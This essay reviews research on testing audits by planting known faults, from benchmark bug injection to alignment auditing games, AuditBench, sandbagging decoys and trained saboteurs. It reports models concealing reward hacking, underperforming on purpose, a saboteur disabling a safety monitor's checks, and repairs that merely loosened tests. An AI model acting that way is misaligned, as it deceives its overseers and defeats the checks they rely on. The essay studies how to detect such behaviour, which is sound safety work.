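A log lists only the faults that someone noticed. To estimate how many an audit misses, researchers can plant faults and count how many it finds. Software testers have long done this, and *CodeAssay* (2026) cites evidence that tests which catch more planted bugs also tend to catch more real ones. But Bures, Herout and Ahmed (2020), in *Open-source Defect Injection Benchmark Testbed for the Evaluation of Testing*, warn that small automatic changes to code may not imitate the complex faults caused by a programmer misunderstanding the specification. Many of the benchmark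 faults in earlier audits were of this kind, with tests that required something the task text did not mention.

*Measuring the Checker* (2026) shows that the share of bugs a check catches depends heavily on which kinds are planted. The researchers planted bugs in programs for graphics processors and kept 7,384 that they could prove were detectable. The benchmark's official check caught 83.1% of them. It caught 91% of textbook bugs, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, but only 77% of bugs at the edges of the data, 72% of timing bugs and 21% of bugs in numerical precision. Real bugs in these programs tend to be one of those last three kinds. If they were split equally among the three, the check would catch only about 57%.

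The test of an auditor can also be wrong. In *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026), researchers planted rule violations in records of what AI agents had done. Their first answer key left out a violation that was already in the records, so it penalised auditors for correctly reporting it. When the researchers planted two faults, the auditor models reported exactly one of them in 62–100% of tasks. The prompts had told the models to expect a single fault or a single altered record, which may explain much of that result.

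### Planting behaviours in models

The same method can test audits that look for hidden goals in a model. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes the auditing game that Marks and colleagues introduced in 2025, in which one team trains a model to have a known problem and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. In the 2025 game, the model had learned to exploit flaws in how its training scored answers to get high rewards, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of four human teams discovered the objective. With four teams, the 95% interval for the success rate is about 19% to 99%.

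People can't play the same auditing game twice, so Anthropic gave it to AI agents. The agents succeeded in 13% of attempts and often failed because they fixated on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar one.

AuditBench has 56 target models, in which Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They used two training methods to plant the behaviours and two to train the models not to confess. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and ended each run with ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which collected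 the model's continuations of many different texts, raised this to 58.0%.

The models' training method affected the agent's success about as much as its tools did. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Some tools also distracted the agent. When it could read summaries of conversations from another auditing program, it questioned the model about a third as often and did slightly worse overall.

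A test that allows ten guesses with no penalty measures recall but gives little information about false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models as decoys. One team produced two models that deliberately underperformed on some tests and three that did not but might have odd habits, such as switching languages. The auditors had 160 person-hours to tell them apart. They caught one underperformer but flagged all three harmless models, so their recall was 50% and their precision 25%. When they could also train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, which is no better than flagging every model.

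In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher working with an automated auditor identified all five correctly within two hours.

| Test | Auditor | Planted problems found | Harmless models cleared |
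|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues' game | Four human teams | By 3 of 4 teams | None included |
| The same game, run by Anthropic | AI agents, pooled | In 42% of attempts | None included |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agent, best tool | In 58% of runs | None included |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | Human team | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Researcher with an AI auditor | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |

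The last two results differ so much partly because Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteurs to hide. One saboteur was asked to repair a safety monitor and disabled its checks instead. The perfect score is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's audit catches open sabotage, but weak evidence about concealed sabotage.

The automated auditor by itself exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually recognised the sabotage in individual transcripts, but it left out the evidence when it summarised about 2,100 of them. The researcher found the other two, which an audit reporting only averages would have missed, by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

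### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

A detection rate for planted behaviours applies to natural ones only if the two are about equally hard to find. Several studies suggest that planted behaviours can be too easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training a model on one narrow subject leaves signs of that subject in the model's internal activity, even when it reads unrelated text. An agent that could see these signs identified the general purpose of the training more than twice as well as agents limited to chat. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the signs. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), models with a planted false belief often revealed it when asked whether they had any surprising beliefs, because the training documents had described the belief as surprising.

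*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the way a habit is planted in a model affects how easily it can be detected. The researchers planted habits such as a preference for Italian food in seven ways, and adjusted the training until nearly all versions showed each habit about equally often. The versions still varied greatly in how easily tools could detect the habit from the model's internal activity. Habits worked into the model's ordinary training, which is closer to how a natural fault would arise, were often harder to detect than those added afterwards.

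Planting can also make a behaviour too hard to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 models with planted behaviours and found that a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Careless training may damage a model and so hide the planted behaviour from such a tool. Taylor and colleagues give another reason, which is that their models underperformed without reasoning about it, whereas a model that chose to underperform might reveal its plan in writing.

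The detection rate for planted faults can therefore be higher or lower than the rate for natural ones. An audit that misses an obvious planted fault still has a weakness that needs repair. To provide strong evidence that it works, an audit should find faults that several teams have planted by different methods.

An audit also has to test a model in realistic situations. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured how well audit transcripts pass for real use. Giving the auditor real instructions, tools and code raised the transcripts' score from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly, so the artificial setting had probably not distorted the result much in these audits.

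### Support without a final authority

*The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) argues that researchers can validate a measurement by comparing it with several kinds of evidence, such as human labels, administrative records and theoretical predictions. On this view, validation can't reveal fundamental truth, but it also need not rank fallible people above fallible AI, so it avoids a regress in which every check needs a more trustworthy check above it.

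Some audit findings need little further support because anyone can repeat the demonstration, such as running a do-nothing agent to see whether it passes a task. Checking the audit itself matters more when it finds nothing or when a finding depends on judgement. Agreement between methods can then help, provided that they make different mistakes. Suppose 20% of a benchmark's tasks are faulty, and each of two methods flags 70% of the faulty tasks and 10% of the sound ones. A task flagged by the first method has a 64% chance of being faulty. If the second method also flags it, the chance rises to 92% if the methods' errors are independent, but stays at 64% if the second method repeats the first one's errors.

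Buchanan and colleagues found that two AI auditors, one built on Claude and one on GPT-5.4, agreed closely about the type of fault in each Terminal-Bench task, scoring 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But only a little over half of the workflow's flags matched the maintainers' repairs, so Buchanan and colleagues treat agreement as a sign that the auditors are consistent, not that they are correct.

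Disagreement between audits can also help estimate how many tasks are faulty. Dan and colleagues audited SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks in two ways. An agent that compared each task's text, tests and solution flagged 161 tasks, and a model that studied failed runs flagged 54. Only 15 tasks were on both lists, and chance alone would produce about 12. Most flags may have been wrong, or each method may have found only a small share of many faulty tasks. In the second case, the overlap gives a rough estimate of the total, as when ecologists estimate an animal population by counting how many animals they catch twice. The second method flagged 15 of the first method's 161 tasks, or 9%. If its 54 flags were the same share of all faulty tasks, there were about 580.

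That estimate assumes that every flag was right and that the methods worked independently, and it is imprecise because the two lists overlapped on only 15 tasks. But Dan and colleagues eventually repaired or removed 480 tasks, and the two lists together contained 200 tasks, at most 42% of those. This suggests that the low agreement came mainly from missed faults.

Wang and colleagues, who built ABA, rank repairs that maintainers make on their own initiative as the strongest evidence for an audit, because the maintainers are trying to fix their benchmark, not to evaluate an auditor. Without searching the web, ABA also flagged the Pylint and SymPy tasks that OpenAI had used to explain why it abandoned SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI chose these two tasks as clear examples, so we can infer little from them about how many subtler faults ABA misses. The Terminal-Bench repairs are less independent evidence,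 since AI agents helped find the faults.

Repairs also need checking. Buchanan and colleagues found that some proposed repairs only made a test lenient enough that the complaint no longer applied, which can let wrong answers pass.

Audits for hidden goals have no comparable list of natural faults and repairs. The nearest substitute is a natural problem that someone discovers some other way, such as the break-in that Anthropic's first search of its transcripts missed. Auditors can add each case to their tests and check whether the audit would now catch it, but there are still too few cases to estimate a detection rate.
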